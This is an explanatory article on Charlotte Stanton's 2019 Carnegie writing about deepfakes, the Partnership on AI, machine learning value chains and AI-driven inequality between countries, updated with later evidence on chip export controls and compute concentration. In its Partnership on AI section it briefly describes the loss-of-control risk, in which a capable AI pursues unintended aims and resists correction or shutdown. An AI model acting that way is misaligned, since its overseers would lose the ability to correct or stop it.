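# Charlotte Stanton on AI, technology competition and geopolitics at the Carnegie Endowment

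## Who is Charlotte Stanton, and what did she do at Carnegie?

Charlotte Stanton is a policy researcher who works on the international effects of advanced technology, especially artificial intelligence (AI). She was the first director of the Silicon Valley office of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a foreign policy think tank in Washington, and a fellow in its Technology and International Affairs Program. In 2019 Carnegie published five short pieces under her name. Two are about which countries will gain from AI and whether poorer ones will fall behind. Two are about deepfakes, which are realistic fake recordings of people, and the fifth explains why Carnegie had joined the Partnership on AI, an industry-backed body.

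Carnegie, founded in 1910, takes no institutional positions on public policy, so its authors' views are their own. Its technology program was young when Stanton worked there. The Carnegie Endowment's *Carnegie Names Director for New Technology and International Affairs Program* (2017) announced the program's first director, Katherine Charlet, that July. According to the Scoville Fellowship's *Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, the program looks for ways to get the most good out of emerging technologies while reducing the risk of large-scale misuse. The Silicon Valley office gave the program a base for working with technologists and company leaders, as well as a think tank's usual contacts among officials and scholars.

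Stanton came to AI from environmental and development policy. According to her Carnegie Endowment staff biography, *Charlotte Stanton*, she worked for the United Nations in Kenya, where she developed and managed projects in Africa, Asia, Europe and Latin America. She then earned an interdisciplinary doctorate at Stanford, and before joining Carnegie she studied the medium-term policy implications of AI at the University of California, Berkeley.

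The best-documented piece of that earlier career is an experiment in Uganda. *Cash for carbon* (Jayachandran, De Laat and colleagues, 2017), which lists Stanton fourth of six authors, reports a randomized controlled trial of whether paying people to leave trees standing slows deforestation. Of 121 villages, 60 were chosen at random to receive the programme for two years, so that later differences between the two groups could be attributed to it. The programme offered households that owned forest 70,000 Ugandan shillings a year for each hectare they conserved. Satellite images showed that tree cover fell by 4.2% in those villages and by 9.1% in the others. The team found no sign that participants had simply moved their felling to nearby land, and valued the delayed carbon emissions at 2.4 times the cost of the programme.

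Carnegie's biography credits Stanton with persuading Ugandan and UN policymakers to back the trial, the first of its kind in the $3.4 billion portfolio of the Global Environment Facility, an international fund for environmental projects. The paper confirms her authorship and the Facility's funding, but the claim that she persuaded policymakers comes from Carnegie, her employer. Her Carnegie pieces rely on published statistics, examples and analogies with earlier technologies rather than experiments. Her years at the UN plausibly explain why the fate of developing countries comes up so often in them, but she did not say so.

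### The five publications

Carnegie published the pieces on its website in this order:

- 28 January 2019: Stanton's *How Should Countries Tackle Deepfakes?* (2019), a question-and-answer piece by Stanton alone.
- 15 May 2019: Stanton's *Joining the Partnership on AI* (2019), a post of a little over 300 words, also by Stanton alone.
- 5 August 2019: *What the Machine Learning Value Chain Means for Geopolitics*, an article by Stanton, Lung and colleagues (2019). The six authors are Stanton, Vivien Lung of Google, Nancy Zhang of the consultancy Cornerstone Research, the Japanese diplomat Minori Ito, the Berkeley political scientist Steven Weber, and Charlet.
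- 2 October 2019: *The World Isn't Ready for AI to Upend the Global Economy*, a question-and-answer piece by Weber and Stanton (2019), with Weber as first author.
- 15 November 2019: *The Legal, Ethical, and Efficacy Dimensions of Managing Synthetic and Manipulated Media*, a collection of four memos that Carnegie commissioned for private meetings on deepfakes and elections. The page lists Stanton, Kadri and colleagues (2019) as its authors.

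Only the January and May pieces can be read as entirely Stanton's own words. She and her co-authors all put their names to the arguments in the August and October pieces, which don't identify who wrote which part.

Stanton is the first listed author of the November collection but signed none of its memos, so citing it under her name alone credits her with four other people's positions. Thomas Kadri, a legal scholar, wrote the memo on American law. David Danks and Jack Parker, philosophers at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote two on ethics, and Megan Metzger of Stanford wrote the one about which responses work. A short unsigned introduction describes the meetings.

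Her known Carnegie publications all date from 2019, and the biography does not say when she arrived or left. The acknowledgements of a later Carnegie Endowment paper on AI and deception list Stanton along with more than three dozen platform representatives, technologists and other experts who had met privately in 2018 and 2019, which suggests that she was working on deepfakes by 2018. Her author note in the August 2019 article lists her as director. *Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, the Hewlett Foundation's notice of a $50,000 grant to Carnegie's cyber policy work, still described the Silicon Valley office as new that month. In June 2023 the Carnegie Endowment (2023) announced a new West Coast office in Palo Alto, Carnegie California, with Ian Klaus as founding director.

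### Machine learning and synthetic media

In August 2019, Stanton and colleagues described machine learning as the branch of AI behind most of the field's technical advances and investment. It differs from ordinary programming, in which a programmer writes instructions and the computer carries them out. Ordinary programming works for arithmetic, where every step is known, but works badly for tasks that people do without knowing exactly how, such as Weber and Stanton's examples of recognising a face or keeping one's balance while catching a football.

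In machine learning, the programmer supplies examples instead of rules. The software uses statistics to find patterns in the examples, makes predictions from those patterns, and improves the predictions by testing them on new data. The August article uses the example of a program that sorts faces into male and female. People first tag a batch of photographs by hand. The algorithm, the step-by-step procedure the computer follows, identifies which features go with which tag and then predicts the tags for untagged photographs.

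Weber and Stanton wrote that computers in this way "develop their own algorithms". More precisely, people design the procedure by which the software learns, but nobody writes the rule it ends up using to tell one face from another. This has two consequences that matter for Stanton's work. A country that wants to do well at machine learning needs data, computing hardware and skilled people as well as clever code, which is the starting point of the August article. And nobody can simply read the final rule and be sure how the software will handle an unusual case.

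The other recurring term in her work is synthetic media, which Stanton defined in the May post as images, audio or video created with AI. A deepfake is a realistic kind of synthetic media that shows a person doing or saying something they did not. The name combines "fake" with "deep learning", a type of machine learning. In her January piece, Stanton explained that the maker of a deepfake video gives an algorithm recordings of two people, an impersonator and a target, and the algorithm generates a new video in which the target moves and talks like the impersonator. The more recordings the algorithm learns from, the more convincing the result.

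In the November memo on law, Kadri reserved "manipulated media" for digital falsifications made without AI. One of his examples of digital manipulation was the film *Forrest Gump*, which altered footage of three past presidents. He limited "synthetic media" to falsifications made with AI, a narrower definition than Stanton's from May. Hers covers any AI-made recording, including an honest one, such as a synthetic voice for a person who can no longer speak because of ALS, a disease of the nerves that control the muscles.

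### Joining the Partnership on AI

Stanton wrote about AI safety by name in only one of the five pieces, the May post. It introduces the work of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings companies, universities and campaigning groups together to agree on good practice in AI. Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft formed the partnership, and Apple joined as a founding member in 2017. Xconomy's *Partnership on AI Adds Corporate, NGO Members, Charts Initial Course* described it as an industry-led attempt to get ahead of the social, ethical and economic problems that AI would bring.

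The Partnership on AI's bylaws limit the companies' formal power by requiring equal numbers of company and non-profit representatives on the board, as summarised in its *Transparency and Governance*. The founders recruited six non-profit directors at the start. But companies supplied more of the revenue than philanthropy did, 53% to 47%, according to the *PAI annual report 2025* (2026).

Carnegie joined the Partnership on AI as one of nine new partners, along with the digital rights organisation Access Now and the product-testing company UL. Carnegie's entry in the announcement, *New Partners To Strengthen Global Community of Practice*, gives only its general mission of advancing peace and does not mention AI. Stanton's post explains why Carnegie joined.

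She began with the benefits, from faster and more accurate medical diagnosis to data centres that use less energy, and called the risks "equally ubiquitous and significant". She named AI accidents, synthetic media, mass unemployment and algorithmic bias (the tendency of some software to treat certain groups unfairly). If people developed or deployed AI hastily, she wrote, such problems could undermine long-standing social, economic and political institutions. She went on to discuss only accidents and synthetic media. She did not take up unemployment or bias in her other Carnegie pieces either, where the economic worry is inequality between countries.

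Accidents fall under AI safety, which Stanton defined as research and regulatory efforts "seeking to ensure that AI systems reliably perform as desired". She thought this especially urgent because AI was entering critical military and energy systems, though she gave no example of a failure in either. She proposed combining technical standards with governance mechanisms, and said technical experts, civil society and governments would have to create them together. The Partnership already had a community of technical experts and civil society organisations, and Carnegie, she wrote, would bring "experience navigating the intergovernmental landscape".

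That division of labour seems sensible. Companies can agree among themselves on how to test a product, but they cannot commit armed forces to anything, so a body that wants standards for military AI needs people who know how governments negotiate. The post does not say how Carnegie would use its experience, and it names no negotiation, international body or planned project.

Stanton also argued that journalists, civil society organisations and social media platforms should cooperate on synthetic media. She warned that a realistic fake of a political leader might set off civil unrest. She thought it "perhaps more worrisome" that people may stop believing real recordings as fakes multiply.

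Her definition of safety is about preventing accidents: a system is safe if it does what its users want every time. A deepfake program that worked as a liar intended would meet that definition, which may be why she treated synthetic media as a separate problem. The post also does not discuss loss of human control, the possibility that a highly capable AI system might pursue aims its makers never intended and resist attempts to correct it or switch it off. Some AI researchers were already warning of this in 2019. Her wording could be stretched to cover it, since such a system would not be performing as desired, but nothing in the post suggests that she had it in mind. Her examples are of AI as a component in weapons and power systems, where the fear is that a part fails. A 300-word announcement is thin evidence of what she thought about the longer run, although the emphasis fits her Berkeley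 research on the medium term.

Carnegie is still a member of the Partnership on AI, whose report for 2025 lists it as a partner and lists the Carnegie-Tsinghua Center for Global Policy separately. The other partners include UN agencies such as UNICEF and the UN Development Programme, as well as South Korea's AI Safety Institute, so Carnegie is no longer an obvious choice for expertise on governments. The list also includes the Future of Life Institute and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, which both work on loss of control over AI.

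The Partnership on AI's *Our Partners* lists Carnegie among 142 partners. It describes partners as attending meetings, helping to write guidance, sitting on steering committees and applying the recommendations in their own organisations. Partners' involvement can vary widely, and the list does not show how active Carnegie has been. The Partnership did pursue one of the two subjects that Stanton stressed, drawing up a framework of responsible practices for synthetic media. Eighteen of the framework's supporters have submitted case studies, with Google and the civil society groups Meedan and Code for Africa supplying the final round.

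## Which countries did the 2019 value chain paper expect to gain from machine learning?

Stanton and her colleagues expected the United States and China to gain most from machine learning, with a handful of other countries doing well in particular parts of the value chain. Most developing countries had barely started, but the authors thought they could still join in, at first by collecting and labelling data. The authors also warned that very uneven gains could cause widespread instability.

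The 2019 value chain paper cited estimates that AI already contributed about $2 trillion to the world economy and might add as much as $16 trillion by 2030. Twenty-four governments had published national AI strategies. The paper argued that, in these conditions, governments were starting to treat data and some computer chips as strategic assets to be kept from rivals.

They gave an example from each of the two biggest spenders. They said a Chinese law that took effect in 2017 made foreign companies store their Chinese customers' data inside China, which made it harder to use that data in services for anyone else. In the United States, the Committee on Foreign Investment, which reviews foreign takeovers for security risks, stopped a Chinese investor from buying "a leading U.S. producer of semiconductors". The official reason was national security, but the authors noted that the decision could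 also help American competitiveness.

The chipmaker was Lattice Semiconductor, and calling it "leading" overstated its position. According to Tim Hwang's *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), which the authors cite, Lattice had 3% of the 2016 market for field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips that the buyer can reconfigure after manufacture. The case was still part of a wider pattern. Hwang also describes American limits in 2015 on selling advanced processors to Chinese supercomputing sites, and a 2014 Chinese plan to put at least $100 billion of public and private money into a domestic chip industry.

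### The five stages and their proxies

A value chain is the series of steps companies take to turn raw materials into something they can sell. Weber and Stanton acknowledged that October that the term calls factories to mind, but they thought it suited AI too. The August article divides machine learning into five stages: data collection, data storage, data preparation, algorithm training and application development. To make the program that sorts faces into male and female, for instance, a company would gather photographs, store them in a data centre, clean and tag them, train an algorithm on them, and build a product around its predictions.

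Much of this is hard to count directly, so the authors used proxy measures, countable things that stand in for what they wanted to know. Their figures for the United States, China and India were:

| Stage | Proxy | United States | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Mobile device users | not given | 1.22 billion | 0.44 billion |
| Data storage | Hyperscale data centres | 40% | part of a 20% share with Japan and the UK | 3–5% |
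| Data preparation | Science and engineering graduates, 2016 | just over 0.5 million | 4.7 million | 2.6 million |
| Data preparation | Mechanical Turk workers, 2018 | 75% | under 0.2% | 16% |
| Algorithm training | Highly cited patent families | 28,031 | 691 | not listed |
| Algorithm training | Sales of graphics chips, 2017 and 2018 | 100% | none | none |
| Application development | Mobile app developers, 2014 | within North America's 29% | within Asia and the Pacific's 33% | within Asia and the Pacific's 33% |

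The authors used mobile devices to measure data collection because phones and tablets had overtaken desktop computers for web browsing in 2016. The totals draw on separate counts of smartphone and tablet users, so people who own both may be counted twice. The authors also saw an opportunity for African countries to grow, since Africa had only 29.7 mobile broadband subscriptions per 100 people, compared with 93.6 in Europe. But the number of phone users in a country doesn't show who ends up with their data, since a Kenyan who uses an American app adds to an American company's data.

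The same ambiguity affects data storage. Hyperscale data centres are facilities that run thousands of servers, often across several sites. The 40% counted as American are in the United States "or owned by U.S. companies", so the figure includes an American-owned centre in Singapore. The authors acknowledged in a note that it is unclear who can get value from such a centre, and that the answer depends on the laws of the countries involved. They did not make the same point about phones.

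Data preparation needs two kinds of worker. Data scientists and engineers clean the data and put them in a usable format, while less skilled workers label examples by hand. The paper uses graduates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) to estimate the size of the first group, and Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks, as a proxy for the second.

The STEM figure counts chemists and civil engineers along with future data scientists. The paper acknowledges that the share of graduates who become data scientists might differ from country to country, but presumes that it would even out over time. Even if it does, the 2016 numbers would still not be comparable across countries.

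Mechanical Turk is a weaker proxy because it is a single American platform and leaves out Chinese workers who label data for Chinese companies. Their work was valuable. In WIPO's *Technology Trends 2019*, a report on AI patents by the UN's intellectual property agency, the investor Frank Chen estimated that labelling that cost an American start-up $2 million might cost a quarter or a tenth as much in China.

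Training algorithms takes skilled people and specialised chips, namely FPGAs and graphics processing units (GPUs), which can do many calculations at once. American companies sold all the GPUs in 2017 and 2018, and 96% of the FPGAs in 2016. Hwang's figures suggest that the 96% is slightly low, because three American firms, Xilinx, Altera and Microsemi, already add up to that share. The paper seems to have left out Lattice, whose sale it used as an example and whose 3% would bring the total to 99%.

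Stanton and colleagues wrote that Taiwan, South Korea and China manufactured about 80% of GPUs and FPGAs in 2016, with Taiwan producing three times as much as the other two combined. They link this figure to a market research bulletin on foundries, the factories that make chips under contract for other companies. The bulletin, as reprinted in Design & Reuse's *Pure-Play Foundry Market Surges 11% in 2016 to Reach $50 Billion!* (2017), covers contract chipmaking of every kind and has no separate figures for GPUs or FPGAs. It also leaves out chips that companies make in their own factories, as Intel does. Intel owned Altera, which had 36% of FPGA sales.

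So the 80% figure does not measure machine learning chips. The dependence on Taiwan was still real. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, had 59% of the contract market and, according to Hwang, made much of the high-performance GPU output for Nvidia, the largest GPU seller.

The proxy for application development is the least informative. The data on app developers were five years old, and the authors reported them only by region, although the title of their source refers to figures by country. Mobile apps also need not use machine learning. The authors called the measure "useful, albeit partial" and had a good reason for wanting one, because apps collect user data that can improve the algorithm and then the app, so an early lead at this stage may reinforce itself. Shares of about 30% each for Asia, Europe and North America cannot show whether that was happening.

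### China's position

China was far ahead in mobile device users, with nearly three times as many as India, and in STEM graduates, with about nine times as many as the United States. It also held the most machine learning patents, both overall and in deep learning.

The results were different when the authors measured patent quality. They counted highly cited patent families, reasoning that later inventors cite the patents that matter. A family is all the filings for one invention. By this measure, the United States led China by about 41 to 1. Japan was a distant second with 6,221 families, and Germany, the UK and South Korea were all slightly ahead of China.

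China was weak in chips too. I-Connect007's *Total Pure-play Foundry Market Expected to Jump 9% This Year* (2016) reported a forecast that Chinese foundries would have 8.2% of the contract chipmaking market that year. Hwang put China's share of the most advanced chip factories at about 6% in 2015.

The numbers behind the patent ratio almost certainly come from WIPO's report, which the article links to elsewhere. The source printed under the article's patent chart is the bulletin about foundries, which has nothing to do with patents. WIPO counted a patent family as highly cited if at least 20 later patents cited it. Its count covers all AI patents, of which machine learning accounts for only about 40%.

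WIPO also sorted the families by the patent office where the inventor first applied, which doesn't show who owns them. Canadian applicants filed first in the United States about five times as often as in Canada, and Israeli applicants followed a similar pattern. So when Stanton and her co-authors wrote that the United States "owns" 28,031 highly cited families, they credited it with some foreign inventions. NCSES, a US government statistical agency, avoids this problem in *Priority patent families granted in artificial intelligence* (2026) by assigning patents to countries based on where the inventors are.

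The age of the patents probably matters more, because patents take years to gather 20 citations and China overtook the United States in new AI filings only in 2014. WIPO warned that the recency of Chinese patents could explain their low citation rate, and that American patents tend to cite many earlier patents, including the applicant's own.

Still, some of the gap is real. Only 4% of AI inventions first filed in China were later filed at a patent office abroad, against at least 25% for the other main offices. That may partly reflect Chinese companies' interest in their home market, but it also suggests that few applicants thought their inventions were worth paying to protect elsewhere. The general pattern has also lasted. *Owning the Intelligence* (2025) found China first in number of AI patents and the United States first in citation impact. The 2019 article was right about the direction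 of the difference, but 41 to 1 is too precise and probably too large.

### The three groups of countries

The paper groups countries by how widely they were investing across the five stages. China and the United States were fast movers, investing heavily in most or all of them. Moderate movers concentrated on a few. Germany, Japan and Taiwan were investing in physical capital such as data centres and supercomputers, and Australia and South Korea in research and STEM education. Slow starters, which included most developing countries, had yet to invest significantly in any stage.

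The article sets no threshold for membership of a group, and most of the proxies do not measure investment. A country can have many phone users without any investment in machine learning, for example. The authors did not place India in any group, even though it ranked second for mobile users, STEM graduates and Mechanical Turk workers and had a share of the data centres. They did not place the UK in one either.

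The 2019 value chain paper singled out Brazil and Kenya as exceptions among developing countries. According to the paper, Brazil had entered the data centre market by using its cheap energy. Electricity there cost $0.13 per kilowatt-hour, compared with $0.20 or more in Western Europe. The paper suggested that Indonesia, South Africa and Argentina, where electricity was even cheaper, might have a similar advantage.

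The paper's own figures only modestly support the idea that cheap electricity attracts data centres. Germany's share of data centres was in the same 3–5% range as Brazil's, despite European electricity prices. Argentina, where power cost $0.01, does not appear on the chart. Companies presumably also care about nearby customers and reliable networks.

Kenya's strength was its internet penetration rate of 83%, which the authors thought made significant data collection possible. In a country of roughly 50 million people, that means about 40 million users, far fewer than China has.

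They saw the most immediate openings for the other slow starters in data collection and data labelling. Tagging images requires digital skills but not English, so the barrier to entry is low. However, the Mechanical Turk data showed little sign that poorer countries were getting this work. After India, the Philippines had the largest share of workers among them, at 0.35%, followed by Venezuela at 0.28%. Two months later, Weber and Stanton were more pessimistic about labelling.

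Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2018), in *Deep learning, deep change*, had tracked the field more directly, through research papers and a directory of technology companies. They found that the leading places had changed a good deal at first and then settled, which suggested that newcomers might be running out of time to join them. Their finding is about research centres, however, and a country that didn't become one could still find work labelling data.

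Stanton and colleagues advised governments to study where in the value chain their countries might have a comparative advantage. They wrote that development agencies could build tools for that analysis and fund strategies to help slow starters find a place in the chain, and that researchers should work out which stage creates the most value.

The whole argument depends on that last question, which the 2019 paper left open. A country could do a lot of work at a stage that pays badly, so figures on who does what can't alone show who gains. The paper did suggest that an answer would have to consider how a data centre's profits depend on local energy prices and on laws about where data must stay. It would also have to consider that a chip may be obsolete in three years, while a well-trained data scientist may be productive for decades. Grigera, in *The Making of AI*, has since argued that the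 global South, apart from China, supplies labour-intensive work and raw materials while most of the value goes elsewhere. If so, the openings that the 2019 paper recommended are among the least rewarding.

### Later research on AI value chains

Published criticism of the article is hard to find, and scholars have developed the idea of an AI value chain largely without it. Foster (2025), in *Openness in AI and downstream governance*, reviews research of this kind and does not discuss the Carnegie article. Muldoon, Valdivia and Badger (2026), in *The politics of artificial intelligence supply chains*, note that scholars disagree about what an AI supply chain is, and divide it into infrastructure, preparation, deployment and electronic waste. Weber and Stanton acknowledged in 2019 that the value chain could be divided in other ways.

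The choice of stages affects which countries look important. In the August article, chips appear only as an input to algorithm training. But trained models also need chips to run, as Hwang had explained the year before, and data centres contain large numbers of them. A later scheme from the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, lists advanced semiconductors as a separate core component. Under that scheme, Taiwan would stand out as the country on which nearly all others depend. Stanton and her co-authors reported Taiwan's share of chip manufacturing but classed it as a moderate mover for its investment in facilities such as data centres and supercomputers.

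China and the United States, the 2019 paper's two fast movers, are still ahead. *Artificial Intelligence: Supply-Chain Chokepoints and the Reach of Industrial Policy* (2026) counts 164 frontier models released in 2025, 79 from Chinese organisations and 68 from American ones.

All five stages cover producing machine learning, but a country may gain more by using what others have made. A hospital in Nairobi can benefit from diagnostic software even if no Kenyan helped build it. Foster makes a related complaint about research on AI value chains in general. He thinks it has concentrated on how companies build models and neglected what happens when other industries adopt them.

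Andersson Lipcsey (2024), in *AI Diffusion to Low-Middle Income Countries*, tried to measure the spread of AI to 16 lower-middle-income countries by tracking their trade links, joint research and exchanges of knowledge between companies. He left out patents because he saw them as a result of a technology's spread and a better guide to later productivity. The 16 countries were well behind the four European ones he used for comparison, but the gap was narrowing.

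## Why did Weber and Stanton expect AI to widen the gap between countries, and has it?

Weber and Stanton expected AI to widen the gap between countries because governments could keep important parts of the technology at home, and countries with an early lead would then pull further ahead. They were largely right about advanced chips, and a few countries now hold most of the world's AI computing power. But finished AI models have spread much more freely than their argument implied, and it is too early to tell whether AI is making poorer countries fall behind in income.

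### The argument of October 2019

Weber and Stanton began with productivity. Making a car or deciding whether a skin sample is malignant takes thousands of steps, which can be changed or rearranged in almost endless ways. Machine learning can predict which changes would help, so it may find savings that people would never have thought of. Weber and Stanton thought estimates of trillions or even tens of trillions of dollars in new wealth were plausible.

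They did not expect this wealth to spread as wealth had under globalisation, when companies built production networks across many countries. Sam Palmisano, a former chief executive of IBM, had described work moving to wherever people could do it best. AI was developing differently, partly because economic nationalism was rising everywhere. Governments also had particular reasons to hold on to AI, because it promised a lasting economic advantage and had military and intelligence uses.

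Weber and Stanton wrote that nobody could contain the basic science, but a government could restrict exports of data and specialised chips, encourage or discourage markets for AI products, and use visa rules to limit where leading researchers worked. It could even move technologies from private companies into the public and defence sectors, though this would have drawbacks.

Early leads would then build on themselves and create "superstar economies". Weber and Stanton compared these to San Francisco and the Bay Area, which have pulled ahead of rural California. No border separates these places, so the comparison suggests that places can grow apart even if no government hoards technology. The argument therefore rests on two causes, state control and the tendency of skilled people and companies to cluster, which require separate evidence.

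Their larger fear was that machine learning might reverse what the economist Richard Baldwin called the Great Convergence. In recent decades inequality had grown inside many countries but shrunk between them, partly because of China's growth and its effects on other developing countries. Weber and Stanton thought this convergence had made the world more stable. They warned that it could reverse because poor countries could no longer count on cheap manufacturing as a first step towards growth, and nobody had found a replacement. The losers might eventually "disrupt or attack the leaders" instead of trying to compete.

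The answers are unattributed, but Weber, the first author, discussed many of the same issues at length in his book *Bloc by Bloc*, so much of the framework may be his. Stanton had already made a similar forecast, though. In August, she and colleagues predicted that machine learning would increase inequality between and within countries.

### Is data labelling an opportunity for poor countries?

The two articles differ on data labelling. The August article called data collection and labelling the "most immediate opportunities" for slow starters. Two months later, Weber and Stanton dismissed labelling as "extremely low-value-add work" that people could do anywhere. They thought it would teach workers little that could help a country move on to designing algorithms or products. They did not mention the earlier, more hopeful view.

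Both can be right, because a quick source of jobs may be a poor route to development. The low barrier to entry that the August piece described as an advantage also lets companies hire from anywhere, which keeps pay down.

The *World Development Report 2026*, the World Bank's book-length study of AI in developing countries, has evidence for each side. Labelling and content moderation have given work to millions of people in those countries. But a 2023 investigation found that some labellers in Kenya earned between $1.32 and $2.00 an hour, when the minimum wage was about $1.20, for work that included looking at graphic material. A few companies, such as Scale AI and Sama, hire from a very large pool of workers and can move the work to another country fairly cheaply. The Fairwork project rated 16 online work platforms on pay, contracts and conditions, and none met its basic standards.

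This supports the October article on pay and bargaining power. It doesn't show whether labellers learn anything useful, which would take a study following them into later jobs. Malaysia's chip industry is an example of a better first step, because its factories leave behind trained engineers and local suppliers, while a labelling contract may leave very little. Companies there spent decades assembling, testing and packaging chips and making simpler ones, and in August 2025 a local firm, SkyeChip, launched the country's first home-grown advanced AI chip.

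Malaysia's experience also counts against Weber and Stanton's pessimism about manufacturing. According to the World Bank, goods that make AI possible, such as semiconductors and data centre equipment, rose from about 13% of world trade in 2023 to nearly 17% by the end of 2025. Low- and middle-income countries supplied about a third of these exports by value. The top five were China, Mexico, Malaysia, Vietnam and Thailand, which all already had large electronics industries. These countries can still grow by exporting manufactured goods, but the poorest countries have yet to show that they can do the same.

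### Have governments kept AI hardware at home?

The United States has tried hard to keep advanced chips from China, though its policy has changed direction several times. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's briefing, traces the controls from October 2022. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. In May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

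In January 2026 the US government loosened its controls on chip sales to China. *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, by the law firm Baker McKenzie, explains that officials would now consider applications to sell certain chips, including Nvidia's H200, case by case instead of presuming they should be denied.

In November 2026 the government tightened the controls again to cover remote access. A Chinese company that cannot import a chip may still be able to rent one abroad over the internet. Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its advanced chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, providing significant computing power to Chinese companies. Data centres already serving such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American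 Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions.

Weber and Stanton said governments could "at least partially" contain specialised hardware, and this part of their forecast has held up well. Containment has been partial, since Washington needed the new rule only because its limits on shipments had not stopped Chinese companies from using the chips. The rule's effects are still unknown. It came into force on 19 November 2026, and the public can comment on it until 19 January 2027.

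The rule also makes it harder for several developing countries to get advanced chips. Morrison Foerster notes that it requires licences to send them to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because someone might divert them to China. Qualifying buyers with American headquarters or an American parent company are exempt. An American cloud company could therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without the licence that a Malaysian competitor would need.

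According to the World Bank, Brazil, Malaysia and Thailand were among the ten countries that attracted the most foreign investment in data centres. The August 2019 article had suggested that cheap electricity might help Brazil and Indonesia compete in this industry. Weber and Stanton were less sure that middle-income countries could use their capital to keep up. The licence rule gives a specific reason for that doubt, because a country that can pay for a data centre and its power can still need Washington's permission to get the hardware.

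### Did the early leads grow?

Computing power is now highly concentrated. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, measured the performance of GPU clusters, which are large sets of graphics chips that work together on the same job. It found that in May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the world's total and China had 15%. Germany, Japan and France, which had been leaders in older kinds of supercomputing, had only marginal shares, even though spending had made Germany and Japan moderate movers in 2019.

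A chart by the writer Dror Poleg, updated in August 2026, shows that the United States and China account for nearly all the computing power used to train frontier models. It covers only the models in an Epoch AI database, so it provides little evidence about the many smaller systems that companies train elsewhere.

Rising costs make it harder for newcomers to catch up. The World Bank reports that the hardware cost of leading AI supercomputers has been growing by a factor of 1.9 each year, and that xAI's Colossus, the most expensive as of June 2025, cost more than $7 billion. Five American companies were on course to invest over $750 billion in 2026, more than Argentina's annual output.

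Skilled people have clustered too. Between 2011 and 2024, the United States gained a net average of about 197 leading AI researchers and inventors a month, while India lost about 200. These figures exclude China. They fit the idea of superstar economies, although they measure people's choices to move rather than governments' use of visas to keep them in or out. But America's monthly gain fell from about 325 in 2022 to 26 in 2025, so an early lead in talent does not always keep growing.

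The same may be true of computing power. In June 2026 the Carnegie Endowment described the American lead as "fragile", because the electricity grid, permit rules and political opposition were making data centres harder to build. China was working to close the gap. Weber and Stanton's feedback loops are real, but these limits can slow them.

### Open models and distillation

Weber and Stanton knew that the science would spread, but they did not discuss companies giving away trained models. DeepSeek and Alibaba in China, Mistral in France, and Google and Meta in the United States have released models with downloadable weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own computers and adapt it without paying for the original training.

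The World Bank cites a count of more than 250 foundation models, the general-purpose models on which developers build applications, from at least 94 companies between 2018 and 2024. More than half had some kind of open licence. The price of processing a million tokens, or short pieces of text, with a model about as good as the one behind the first ChatGPT also fell from roughly $20 in late 2022 to $0.07 two years later.

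The US AI Diffusion Rule would have put export controls on the weights of certain models. The November 2026 rule formally removed that category, as Morrison Foerster explains, and also tightened controls on chips.

Developers can also learn from models whose weights remain private. In distillation, they train a new model on a stronger model's answers, so that it acquires some of the same abilities at a much lower cost. This makes an early lead less likely to last, because the leader's progress also helps its followers. But because distillation requires a stronger model to learn from, it helps developers keep up more than it helps them overtake, and they still need chips to train and run the new model.

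A lead in hardware does not always bring a lead in models. *Artificial Intelligence: Supply-Chain Chokepoints and the Reach of Industrial Policy* counted more frontier models from Chinese organisations than from American ones in 2025, although China had only 15% of cluster performance that May. The count depends on which models qualify as frontier and does not measure their quality, but it is hard to reconcile with the simple view that the country with the most chips pulls steadily ahead.

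Open models may become scarcer. The open share of notable new models fell from 56% in 2020 to about 40% in 2025, according to the World Bank, and Meta kept the weights of its Muse Spark model private. Users can keep the models they already have, but they will become outdated. That matters most in work such as fraud detection and cyberdefence, where criminals are improving their tools too. Running any model for large numbers of people also requires a data centre, so it still matters who controls the chips.

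### Can countries benefit without building their own models?

Indermit Gill, the World Bank's chief economist, thinks developing countries "do not need large models or big data centers" to benefit from AI. In *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026), he argues that they can adapt small, cheap tools to local needs in medicine, education and farming. They would first adopt existing AI, then adapt it, and only later try to advance the technology. This is one answer to Weber and Stanton's complaint that machine learning had no formula for economic development.

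Many companies are already following it. The World Bank examined about 3,600 AI start-ups in developing countries and found that 72% adapted existing technology for other businesses, while fewer than 1% worked on advancing AI itself. India had more AI-related activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, than any high-income country except the United States.

Gill's argument is convincing, but it doesn't show that the gap will close. A cheap diagnostic tool could make life much better in a poor country while richer countries gain even more from AI. Whether the gap is growing depends on how widely rich and poor countries each use AI and how much they earn from it.

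### Are poorer countries falling behind?

The table shows the development report's estimates of ChatGPT use beside separate World Bank figures on co-location data centres, which rent space to many customers. The data-centre figures exclude centres that large technology companies build for themselves.

| Country income group | Share of co-location data centre capacity, June 2025 | Internet users who use ChatGPT, April 2025 |
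|---|---|---|
| High | 77% | nearly 25% |
| Upper-middle | 18% | 5.8% |
| Lower-middle | 5% | 4.7% |
| Low | under 0.1% | 0.7% |

The estimates of use are rough because they greatly undercount China, where people mostly use other chatbots, and may count the same person twice in rich countries, where people often own several devices. The gap between countries is smaller among businesses. A World Bank survey found that 20% of firms in six developing countries had recently used an AI chatbot, compared with 34% in the United States. The difference was 7 percentage points among small firms and 24 points among medium and large ones. American firms were also more than twice as likely to use AI agents or to automate whole processes.

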